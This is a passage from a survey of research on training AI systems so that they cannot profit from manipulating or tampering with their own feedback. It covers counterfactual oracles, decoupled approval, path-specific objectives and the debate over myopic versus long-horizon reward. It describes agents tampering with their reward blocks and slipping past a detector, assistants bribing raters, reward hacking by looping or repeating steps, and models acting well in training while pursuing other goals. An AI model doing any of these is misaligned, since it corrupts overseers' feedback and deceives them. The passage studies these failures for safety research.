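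RLHS could still have problems with longer customer interactions. If the simulation ran from Monday to Friday and included the chatbot's later answers, Monday's answer could earn a good hindsight rating by preparing the customer for Friday's. Liang's group tested one shopping decision at a time, and they acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptable simulations.

An experiment in the simulated shop could distinguish between the two explanations. Half of the training runs would use a correct outcome measure, and the rest would use one with a known flaw, such as counting a feature as present whenever the shop's list doesn't specify it. Within each half, some customers would have one conversation and others would have two, the first of which could set up the second. The simulated customer would be the same in every run. The table shows where hindsight training should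 produce bad advice if only one of the explanations is right.

| Outcome measure | Conversations | If the measure matters | If the number of steps matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | One | Good advice | Good advice |
| Correct | Two | Good advice | Bad advice |
| Flawed | One | Bad advice | Good advice |
| Flawed | Two | Bad advice | Bad advice |

The two middle cases are the informative ones. Each version would also need a chatbot trained on a rater's forecast alone, to show whether hindsight caused the bad advice or merely failed to prevent it. The researchers would have to judge the advice by the products' true features, because bad advice would score well on the flawed measure.

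## Grading answers only on outcomes they could not have caused

RLHS kept a chatbot's claims from distorting a simulated outcome by leaving them out of the simulator's prompt. A developer can get similar protection with real outcomes by grading only answers that nobody has read. An oracle would be useless if all its answers stayed hidden, so Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed hiding a small, random share and grading only those. Under this scheme, called counterfactual grading, an answer earns reward only for how well it fits events it could not have influenced.

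### Scoring the answers nobody reads

Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. If it does, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits, measures F and scores o against it.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

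The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

E is the event that the answer is erased, I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Its choice of answer can't change that value.

Take the bank whose depositors react to forecasts. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if they see no forecast, and 0.1 + 0.8p once they have read a forecast of p. If the system erases one forecast in a hundred and uses the Brier score, the expected reward is:

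−0.01 × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21]

The factor of 0.01 is the same for every forecast, so the table leaves it out.

| Announced p | Expected loss if graded after depositors read it | Expected loss if graded only when erased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.226 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The best answer is now 0.3. Announcing 0 no longer has an advantage, because the depositors it would have calmed never see the graded copy. But the forecast they read is slightly wrong, because announcing 0.3 raises the chance of a run to 0.34.

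The gap was larger in a small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, in which a simple neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Once people had read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the forecasts people read remained about 23% too low. For example, a company that would have made 6 got a forecast of 6 and then made 7.8. If people had read a forecast of 10.5 instead, it would have been correct.

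Predicting what would happen without the forecast is sometimes more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. Such a prediction can also be correct when any published forecast would be wrong. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and this prevents the cases. Otherwise they do nothing, and the cases come. If they also do nothing when they see no forecast, a counterfactual oracle can correctly answer that many cases are coming. The paper's own solution is to forecast cases separately for each policy, which also shows policymakers that distancing would work.

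### What erasure cannot grade

This method has trouble with advice because nobody can follow an erased answer. If the system erases its advice about televisions, the shopper buys what she would have bought anyway. Her satisfaction a month later doesn't depend on the advice, so every answer earns the same reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased.

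A developer could turn the advice into a forecast, such as how satisfied the shopper will be if she buys B. The system could then grade the erased forecasts for shoppers who bought B without being told to. But people who choose B for themselves may like it more than people who buy it on advice, so the forecast could be accurate for the first group and too high for the second.

Erased cases also have to resemble the cases in which people read the answer. Choosing them at random after the oracle has answered helps a lot, for the reason Christiano gave about unpredictable reviews, but people can still notice an erasure. If depositors expect a forecast every morning, a missing one may frighten them, and the oracle will learn to predict what happens to a bank when its forecast is missing.

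People who get no answer will also be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think repeated questions are likely in practice, because an oracle's operators would want every question answered and might ask again in different words.

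They also describe two companies that each run a counterfactual oracle. In the bank example, suppose depositors still see one company's forecast when the other company erases its own. Each oracle then does best by answering 0.1 + 0.8 times the other's forecast, which is possible for both only if both answer 0.5. This is the self-consistent forecast again, and the 0.3 no longer appears. Neither oracle can gain by announcing 0, because neither affects the outcome that determines its own grade. But if there were several self-consistent forecasts, the scoring rule wouldn't determine which one the pair gave.

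Erasing one answer in a hundred also means that 10,000 questions produce only 100 grades, and 100 people go without an answer. In the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one commenter worried that learning would be very slow and that the thousands of zeros for answers people had read would disrupt training. Others suggested skipping the training update for the answers people had read. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use the erased answers only to keep it up to date.

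*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But the answers then depend on how well the oracle models a world in which nobody reads them, and without real erasures there is less evidence to correct that model.

### Whether the grader is safe

Erasure hides the answer from people, but the automatic grader still receives it. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if the grader only measured the distance between a stored answer and an independently recorded result. Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, so a capable enough oracle might find an answer that interferes with it. Making the grader hard to hack would then be the same problem as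 keeping the oracle confined.

Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, wouldn't push a model towards such an attack. The danger would come from a model that had somehow come to aim at making the grader record a good score. Dai added that this model would behave just like a harmless one in every training episode without an attack, so grades alone couldn't distinguish the two.

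Dai then revised his original claim. Even a model that aimed for a true match between its answer and the result might change the result to get one. Developers need a model that predicts as though it had no influence on the result, even if it does, and he called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". I_E takes away the reward for influencing readers, but a model might still learn an aim that gives it some other reason to influence them.

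Dai also described a failure that can happen even if the oracle has no bad aim. If the oracle expects a hostile government or another AI to seize control of its grading, the best-scoring answer is whichever one the new controller would reward.

### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, whose advice can be graded even when people follow it. People read every answer, but the oracle has to choose from a short list of answers they consider safe, which may be just "yes" and "no". For example, it could be asked to pick the research project most likely to succeed from a list. The funder pays for that project and for another chosen at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

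This restricts what the oracle can say but still lets its answer affect the outcome. If it names one of five shares and investors rush to buy that share, almost any choice can prove correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also warn against combining oracles. If a message is safe when chosen from at most 32 options, two oracles that each supply half of an answer can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. People should grade the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, both oracles could be rewarded for a harmful message that neither could send alone.

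### Rating one action and carrying out another

An action can also raise its own reward by changing the rater or the equipment that records her ratings. In Christiano's scheme of occasional reviews, the system never carried out an action that the operator scored. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to collect a rating at every step while the agent keeps acting:

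1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action a to carry out and a query k to have rated.
2. It carries out a.
3. The supervisor says how much she would approve of k in the situation where the agent made its choice.
4. The agent receives the rating, which the effects of a may have corrupted.
5. Training makes k more or less likely according to that rating, and leaves a alone unless the two happen to be the same.

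This is still approval rather than an outcome grade, because the supervisor judges an action whose results she may never see. Training is myopic, so her rating has to include her forecast of the action's later effects.

Suppose a shop's assistant can send a useful reply, which a customer would rate 3, or an unhelpful reply with an unauthorised voucher, which she would rate 2 on its merits. A customer who has just received a voucher adds 2 to any rating she gives. The assistant currently sends each reply half the time.

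| Reply being rated | Ordinary rating | Average decoupled rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful reply | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Voucher reply | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With ordinary ratings, the bribe always raises the voucher reply's rating. Decoupling makes the bribe equally likely to raise either reply's rating, so the useful reply keeps its true lead of one point.

Uesato and colleagues proved this for any policy, provided that corruption takes a simple form:

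recorded rating = true approval of k + c

The amount c may depend on the situation that a led to, but not on k. Adding the same expected amount to every query's rating can't make all the queries more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. So the update is, on average, the same as it would be without tampering.

Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings only of actions like themselves. Suppose a voucher made customers add 2 to their ratings of voucher replies and nothing to their ratings of useful ones. The average decoupled rating of the voucher reply would then be 2 plus twice the share of customers who had just received one. The useful reply would still win if that share were below a half, but above a half the voucher reply would win and training would make it even more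 common. They suspect that decoupling can still work if such actions are rare enough, as it does in this example, but they leave the general case open.

Drawing a separate action to carry out gives no protection if the words of a query themselves sway the customer who rates it. This is a more basic limit for an assistant that only talks. A customer doesn't get a voucher by reading about one in a query, but she does read a flattering query before she rates it.

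### Apples and movable ratings

The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The room also contains the blocks that store the agent's feedback. The distance between two blocks represents a number, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own score. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

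| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling, from training agents on approval with a one-step horizon. These agents had no reason to seek out the blocks, and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing by tampering. It helped less with another learning algorithm, Q-learning, where it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

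The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time. Decoupled approval needed no detector, and its approval signal included no penalty for tampering. But that signal came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about human supervisors, who may find it hard to judge actions they never see carried out. Each result is also an average of only two training runs.

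### Leaving out the gains that pass through the reader

Counterfactual grading cuts off every effect of an answer, including the useful ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed cutting only selected paths in the causal diagram. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent still earns reward for its other effects, but the calculation holds the delicate part at the value it would have had after some default action:

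path-specific reward = U(a, Z_ā)

U is the total reward, a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed the default. Nothing the agent does now can change Z_ā, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state.

In the television shop, the delicate state could be what the shopper wants, and the default answer could be a plain list of features. In the calculation, she hears the argument against 8K but still wants 8K, so she doesn't buy B. The 3.5 below is an invented rating for an assistant whose argument didn't change what she wants.

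| Answer | Rating a month later | Rating with her wants held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: none of them has 8K | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| False: A has 8K | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Persuasive: buy B instead | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The honest answer now scores highest, which it did not do under any rating or sales figure in the original example. This result depends on what the designer declares delicate. An answering system helps people mainly by changing their beliefs. If the designer had also declared the shopper's beliefs about the televisions delicate, the calculation would have left out everything she learned, and telling the truth would have scored no higher than lying. The designer has to separate what the shopper wants from what she knows, but an argument that 8K's extra detail is invisible at normal viewing distance changes both.

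The developer also has to estimate Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state as it was at the start. CollabLLM in effect freezes the state when it scores a conversation against a goal written down beforehand. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone aren't enough, and the developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions, because nobody can observe a person who has been through a conversation but still has the wants she would have had without it.

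In a simple test, the method stops an agent from deliberately pushing a person out of its way, but not from taking advantage of an accidental push. The agent must reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the person's position is declared delicate, the agent takes the long path because it calculates as if the short one will stay blocked. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. By the same logic, an assistant that unintentionally changed a shopper's mind would go on to sell her whatever she now wanted.

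The method therefore relies on what the researchers call stability, meaning that side effects nobody aimed for are unlikely to do harm. Their other test used the simulated news service of Krueger's group and treated users' interests as the delicate state. All three ways of estimating that state slowed the drift in those interests without meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and accurate recommendations showed them the same topics more often. People may be more stable than these users, but the researchers say stability is hard to prove.

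### A predictor with no stake in its effects

The designs described so far let training continue on live outcomes and try to remove the agent's influence from the grade. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for anything that happens after people start using it. The ban also covers choosing between versions, so a company couldn't keep whichever version had the smallest errors on live events. The company could still record those events as data for a later training run.

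This predictor isn't blind to its own influence. It learns to answer questions of the form "how likely is a run on the bank if the system announces q?", and separate code then looks for an announcement that agrees with its own effects:

q = predicted chance of the event if the system announces q

For the depositors described above, that is 0.5, whereas a counterfactual oracle would give 0.3. If several announcements qualify, the code selects one using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one. In the bank example from Oesterheld's group, 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate, and such a rule could select 10%. The system would then be steering the depositors, but because of a rule somebody wrote rather than a tendency it learned in training.

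The training data also separate facts from claims. They record measurements as facts, but most text as something a particular person said, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say and want without imitating them.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a safety filter on its answers:

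P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the errors for their effects. The theorem derives a bound from these two arguments but doesn't prove them. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

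*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor might check the work of other AI systems, for instance by estimating the risks of a software patch before an agent installs it. It states that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people. That is a fair description of the reward, but the formal paper claims only that a dangerous trained model is unlikely if the paper's assumptions hold. It also sets out requirements for a system that its authors have not yet built.

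Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. A result from Hudson suggests that the starting point matters. He took networks that had already learned to steer a simulated user and retrained them with forecasts that could not affect the decision, as if on historical data. The steering declined, but more slowly and less completely than when he made two different forecasts from the same network compete.

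## Can an approval signal be turned into a reward signal?

In myopic training, a rater scores each action as the agent takes it, and the agent learns from that score alone. Because the agent gets no reward for the later effects of its actions, somebody else has to decide which effects are worth having. In a 2020 online debate, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this is a large sacrifice for little safety. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, defended myopic training.

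### The forecast inside an approval score

Ngo first argued that approval takes more work to provide. A developer who trains a Go program on results needs only code that works out who won, but training it on approval requires a rater who knows how good each move is, and who therefore understands the game better than the program does. Ngo thought that needing such a rater would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

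He then asked what perfect approval would be. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s. The ideal score is the action's long-run value:

Q*(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], taking a now and the best available action at every later step

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* earns as much reward as possible, so Farquhar and colleagues could prove that MONA finds the best policy when approval is ideal. But Q* is a forecast of outcomes, and a rater who wants a capable agent has to make that forecast for every action. A rater who rewards outcomes can wait and observe them instead.

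Shah agreed that this is a handicap wherever people can specify the right reward. But some effects take a century to appear, so somebody has to predict them. He wanted the rater to make those predictions, with the agent's help if necessary, because nobody had a good way to ensure that an agent acting on its own predictions would choose what people consider good. Ngo accepted that feedback on very long plans must include forecasts, but he objected to ignoring results that arrive within minutes or weeks.

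### Converting approval into reward

Ngo also pointed out that any approval function can become an ordinary reward with the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the situation that a leads to, and the maximum is over every action a′ available there. The agent's reward is the approval for its action minus the discounted approval for the best action it could take next. If it then takes that best action, the next reward adds back what was subtracted.

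Suppose an assistant talks to a shopper on Monday and again on Friday, and γ is 0.9. On Monday, the rater gives 0.8 for asking about her budget and 0.5 for recommending a television straight away. On Friday, the best answer scores 0.9 if the assistant knows the budget and 0.5 if it doesn't. Nothing follows Friday's answer, so its converted reward equals its approval.

| Monday's answer | Approval | Converted reward on Monday | Discounted reward on Friday | Total |
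| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about her budget | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Recommend at once | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The totals equal Monday's approvals, so an agent that maximises the sum of R makes the same choice as a one-step agent that maximises M. This match depends on the long horizon. A one-step agent trained on the converted reward would recommend a television at once, because 0.05 is more than −0.01.

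Shah accepted the formula but saw no reason to use it. Approval already identifies the action to take, whereas with the converted reward the agent must derive it again from a sum. Ngo agreed that conversion alone would make training harder. He expected a benefit only if the rater also corrected her earlier scores after seeing the results. The maximum is also hard to find, because a chatbot has far too many possible replies for anyone to rate them all. Ngo thought, though, that a rater who could give good approval could also find a nearly equivalent reward.

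Alex Turner questioned whether the equivalence shows that approval carries the same dangers as reward. If someone gave every action a random score, an agent that followed the scores would behave randomly, and the formula would still supply a reward that made this behaviour optimal. That would be no reason to think the agent was likely to seek power. Turner argued that showing approval to be as dangerous as reward requires examining how the rater chooses her scores.

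The equivalence also fails if the agent can tamper with its feedback. Unlike a one-step agent, an agent with a long horizon gains by reaching a situation where every score is high. Ngo agreed but thought this would rarely matter, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its own training code, and one that rewrote it deliberately would already have dangerous aims. The apple-collecting experiment by Uesato and colleagues confirmed the difference between the two kinds of agent, but it is a poor test of Ngo's main point, because any agent could bump into the blocks that stored its feedback.

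### Waiting for the reply to an email

Ngo illustrates the value of hindsight with an agent that sends an email. In myopic training, the rater has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In ordinary training, she can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent for it, and the training algorithm then credits the email for that later reward.

Shah answered that a rater in myopic training can also wait to see the whole exchange, then approve or disapprove of each message separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would make the rater's job easier. But if the agent's first ten messages win the rater over to a bad plan before she rates them, she will rate all ten too highly. Her ratings then give those messages credit for persuading her, so the agent gains as much from manipulating her as it would in ordinary training.

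Shah conceded that a rater who worries about manipulation over ten messages shouldn't wait for ten messages before rating. But a rater who rates earlier learns less from the results, and hindsight ratings involve the same trade-off. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval fits Ngo's argument, but its flawed outcome measure would explain the result even if no rater was manipulated.

### What a small mistake is worth

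Shah's main reason for preferring approval was that people make less dangerous mistakes with it. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best policy, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. One of his examples was a boat-racing game. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain that the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles, hitting the same ones repeatedly, and never completed a lap. A person watching would not have approved of the circling.

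Some invented numbers show how the same error can have different effects. An assistant can finish a task, which is worth 5, or send a message saying that it is still working on it, which is worth nothing and may lose the customer. A careful rater would give the delaying message an approval of 4, because the task might still get done later. Now suppose that somebody overrates the message by 0.1. If the error is in the reward and γ is 0.99, sending such messages forever earns:

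0.1 + 0.099 + 0.09801 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

| Where the error of 0.1 enters | Finish the task | Send a delaying message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, added up over time | 5 | 10, by sending them forever |
| Approval, for this choice only | 5 | 4.1 |

Because of the reward error, the agent could also lose nearly 5 points on preparatory steps that stop people from interrupting it and still end up with a higher total. The approval error can't offset any step that the rater marks down by more than 0.1.

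Approval does worse when a close choice keeps recurring. If a delay loses only 0.05 points, the rater should give it 4.95. With the error she gives it 5.05, so the agent delays. It faces the same choice at the next step, delays again, and never finishes, so the small losses add up to all 5 points. Shah's argument therefore works better against dramatic failures, which at some point require an action the rater would clearly reject, than against slow ones.

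Ngo answered that a small flaw in how a manipulated rater forms her ratings can raise the score of every action that leads to the same bad result, so the number of affected actions is a poor measure of the size of the error. Turner thought that a dangerous plan would require many roughly independent approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the rater judges each action by whether it leads somewhere good. A mistake about where the plan leads would therefore affect her rating of every step.

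The random errors in Camera Dropbox made short-horizon agents fail more often but didn't make them hack, as Shah would expect. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators' errors were consistent, and one-step training was enough to produce answers that exploited them. That fits Ngo's point about consistent errors, though each trick took only one answer and none was part of a longer plan.

### Whether a rater can avoid imagining the plan

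Ngo doubted that a rater could stay independent of a plan simply by rating it early. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and is rated on each one. The agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the rater has to predict where the book is going. If she predicts it in enough detail, the propaganda can influence her before the agent has written it, and she rewards the paragraph that leads towards it.

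If she settled for a rough forecast, Ngo argued, she couldn't reward plans that depend on details, such as making exactly the bolts a rocket will need months later, and she would train a less useful agent. He thought engineering usually depends on finer details than persuasion does, so a forecast vague enough to prevent the agent from manipulating her would also be too vague for building a rocket.

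In small tasks, a rough forecast works better than this suggests. Farquhar and colleagues note that their ratings captured very little. In the loan task, the rating for the first step checked only whether the summary mentioned nationality, yet the trained model still made about the best decisions possible without using nationality. However, the task had only two steps, and the final decision had its own reward. Heath, whose agents mostly failed with learned approval, concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build approval models with enough foresight without making hacking rewarding again. Nobody has tried this on a task like the rocket.

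Shah thought the rater would often be more capable than the agent. The rater might be a person with many AI assistants, or a judge listening to two AI systems debate. Such a rater could recognise a good action without tracing its consequences. Most people reject killing one person for organs that would save five others, and Shah doubted that they first predict and compare the outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that any approval good enough to train a capable agent would come from predicting them. The two agreed that this was their main disagreement. Shah also conceded that if the agent were more intelligent than the rater, the rater would probably have to focus on consequences.

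### What people's preferences measure

Shah had also said that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. In one of its illustrations, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The agent loses 2 points on each of two short stretches of path, but one stretch follows the best route and the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it could have been. A rater who added up the rewards would be indifferent between the two, but most people prefer the stretch that follows the best route.

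Knox and some of the same colleagues had earlier compared both accounts with real people's choices. The choices fitted better with the account in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one than with the account in which they add up rewards. So when people compare two pieces of behaviour, their preferences seem to include a forecast, as approval does, which is a problem for developers who assume they have measured reward. The forecast may also be wrong.

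### Adding up judgements of usefulness

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how harmful this mistake can be. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which earns 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, which earns −1 but leads directly to a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

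Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent needs 98 steps on average to leave the common state, so a full round takes 100 steps. A rater who knows the intermediate state is useful gives it 2 instead of −1.

| Behaviour | True average reward per step | Average with the mistaken reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep going round to the goal | (−1 + 100) / 100 = 0.99 | (2 + 100) / 100 = 1.02 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 2 |

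An error of 3 points, on a scale where the goal is worth 100, makes the worst possible behaviour score highest. Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed share of long-run value in the reward, however small. The agent will stay in the intermediate state if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

They also showed how such a reward can arise. Suppose people compare two moves from the same situation and choose partly by where each one leads. A standard method for learning rewards from preferences assumes that they considered only immediate rewards. With unlimited data, the method learns a reward for each state equal to its full long-run value, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward ends up in the intermediate state even if the goal is worth only slightly more than 1.

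An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to the states people want but can keep revisiting states that are only useful on the way there. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. Its player climbs a ladder to reach a key, and the game ends once the level is complete. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a learned reward, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

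Marklund and colleagues imagine the same failure in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask the patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer each time. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts would probably give credit for that first minute. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A rater who judged one session at a time would probably notice that the patient was ready for more and score a longer exercise higher than another minute. Marklund and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that their exact definition of a mixed reward is probably too strict to fit real ones.

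### Subtracting before adding

Approval is therefore unsafe as a long-horizon reward unless the developer first removes the part that would be counted again at later steps. Ngo's formula does this by subtracting the best approval available at the next step. Knox and colleagues studied a score that subtracts the best approval available at the current step instead:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, a′)

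This score, the optimal advantage, is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. On Monday, asking about the budget would score 0 and recommending a television would score −0.3. No sequence of actions can total more than 0, so repeating a loop of actions never scores higher than finishing the task. Over a whole task, the total differs from the total under Ngo's formula only by an amount that depends on the starting situation, so the same behaviour maximises both.

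Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policy whatever the value of γ. In practice, developers have to learn the scores from comparisons, which can't determine their overall level. Adding 0.1 to every score changes neither people's apparent preferences between stretches of equal length nor the behavior of an agent that picks the highest score at each step. But an agent that adds the scores up can now earn 10 by never finishing. If the scores are too low instead, that agent may rush to end a task that it should continue.

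To test this, Knox and colleagues trained agents in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. They compared adding up the learned scores with picking the highest score at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better by checking whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. The difference disappeared when they shifted the scores so that the best action in every situation scored exactly 0. They consider picking the highest score at each step simpler and more appropriate for scores of this kind.

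They also offer a new interpretation of how companies train chatbots. Developers usually optimise the learned score one reply at a time, even though a conversation has many turns. This is hard to justify if the score measures reward, because it ignores the later turns. It is correct if the score measures how far a reply falls short of the best one, because the rater has already taken those turns into account. On this interpretation, ordinary RLHF already combines myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, although nobody designed it to.

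Developers of reasoning models have run into this problem with process rewards, which score each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model can collect a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies is to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences largely cancel when the algorithm adds them up, much as in Ngo's formula, so the model no longer gains by adding steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed scores learned to write only thinking steps without ever solving the problem. Its remedy was to let the lowest-scoring step determine the total. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists repetition and "reasoning without solving" among the common forms of reward hacking.

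### Short-sighted training and far-sighted reasoning

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't have to produce an agent that thinks only about the next step. If the rater's approval reflects long-run value, the agent scores best by working out where each action will lead. An agent with ordinary training benefits from the same reasoning because, as the conversion formula shows, both agents are looking for the same action and only the form of the feedback differs. Farquhar and colleagues similarly observe that language models learn to predict one word fragment at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

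A one-step horizon therefore limits what training rewards, but not what the agent can foresee. Shah based his case for myopic training on which mistakes people make when they give feedback, and never counted short-sighted reasoning among its main benefits. Ngo was more interested in adding some myopic supervision to a largely ordinary training process, and thought that building an agent that doesn't reason from long-term consequences would require other ideas.

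Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher in the debate, did want agents whose reasoning is short-sighted, because he hoped they wouldn't behave well during training just to pursue some other goal later. He suggested training a model to imitate an overseer, scoring it only by how closely its answer matches the one she would have given. She never judges whether the model's answer would be useful, so the model can't raise its score by persuading her that it is. But an overseer with a goal chooses her answers by thinking about that goal, and the model may have to do the same to imitate her well. The participants didn't settle what in the training would favour a model that aims to match her answer over one that has adopted her goal. The two models could give identical answers throughout training, and experiments that record only what an agent does, as most of the MONA experiments did, can't tell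 them apart.
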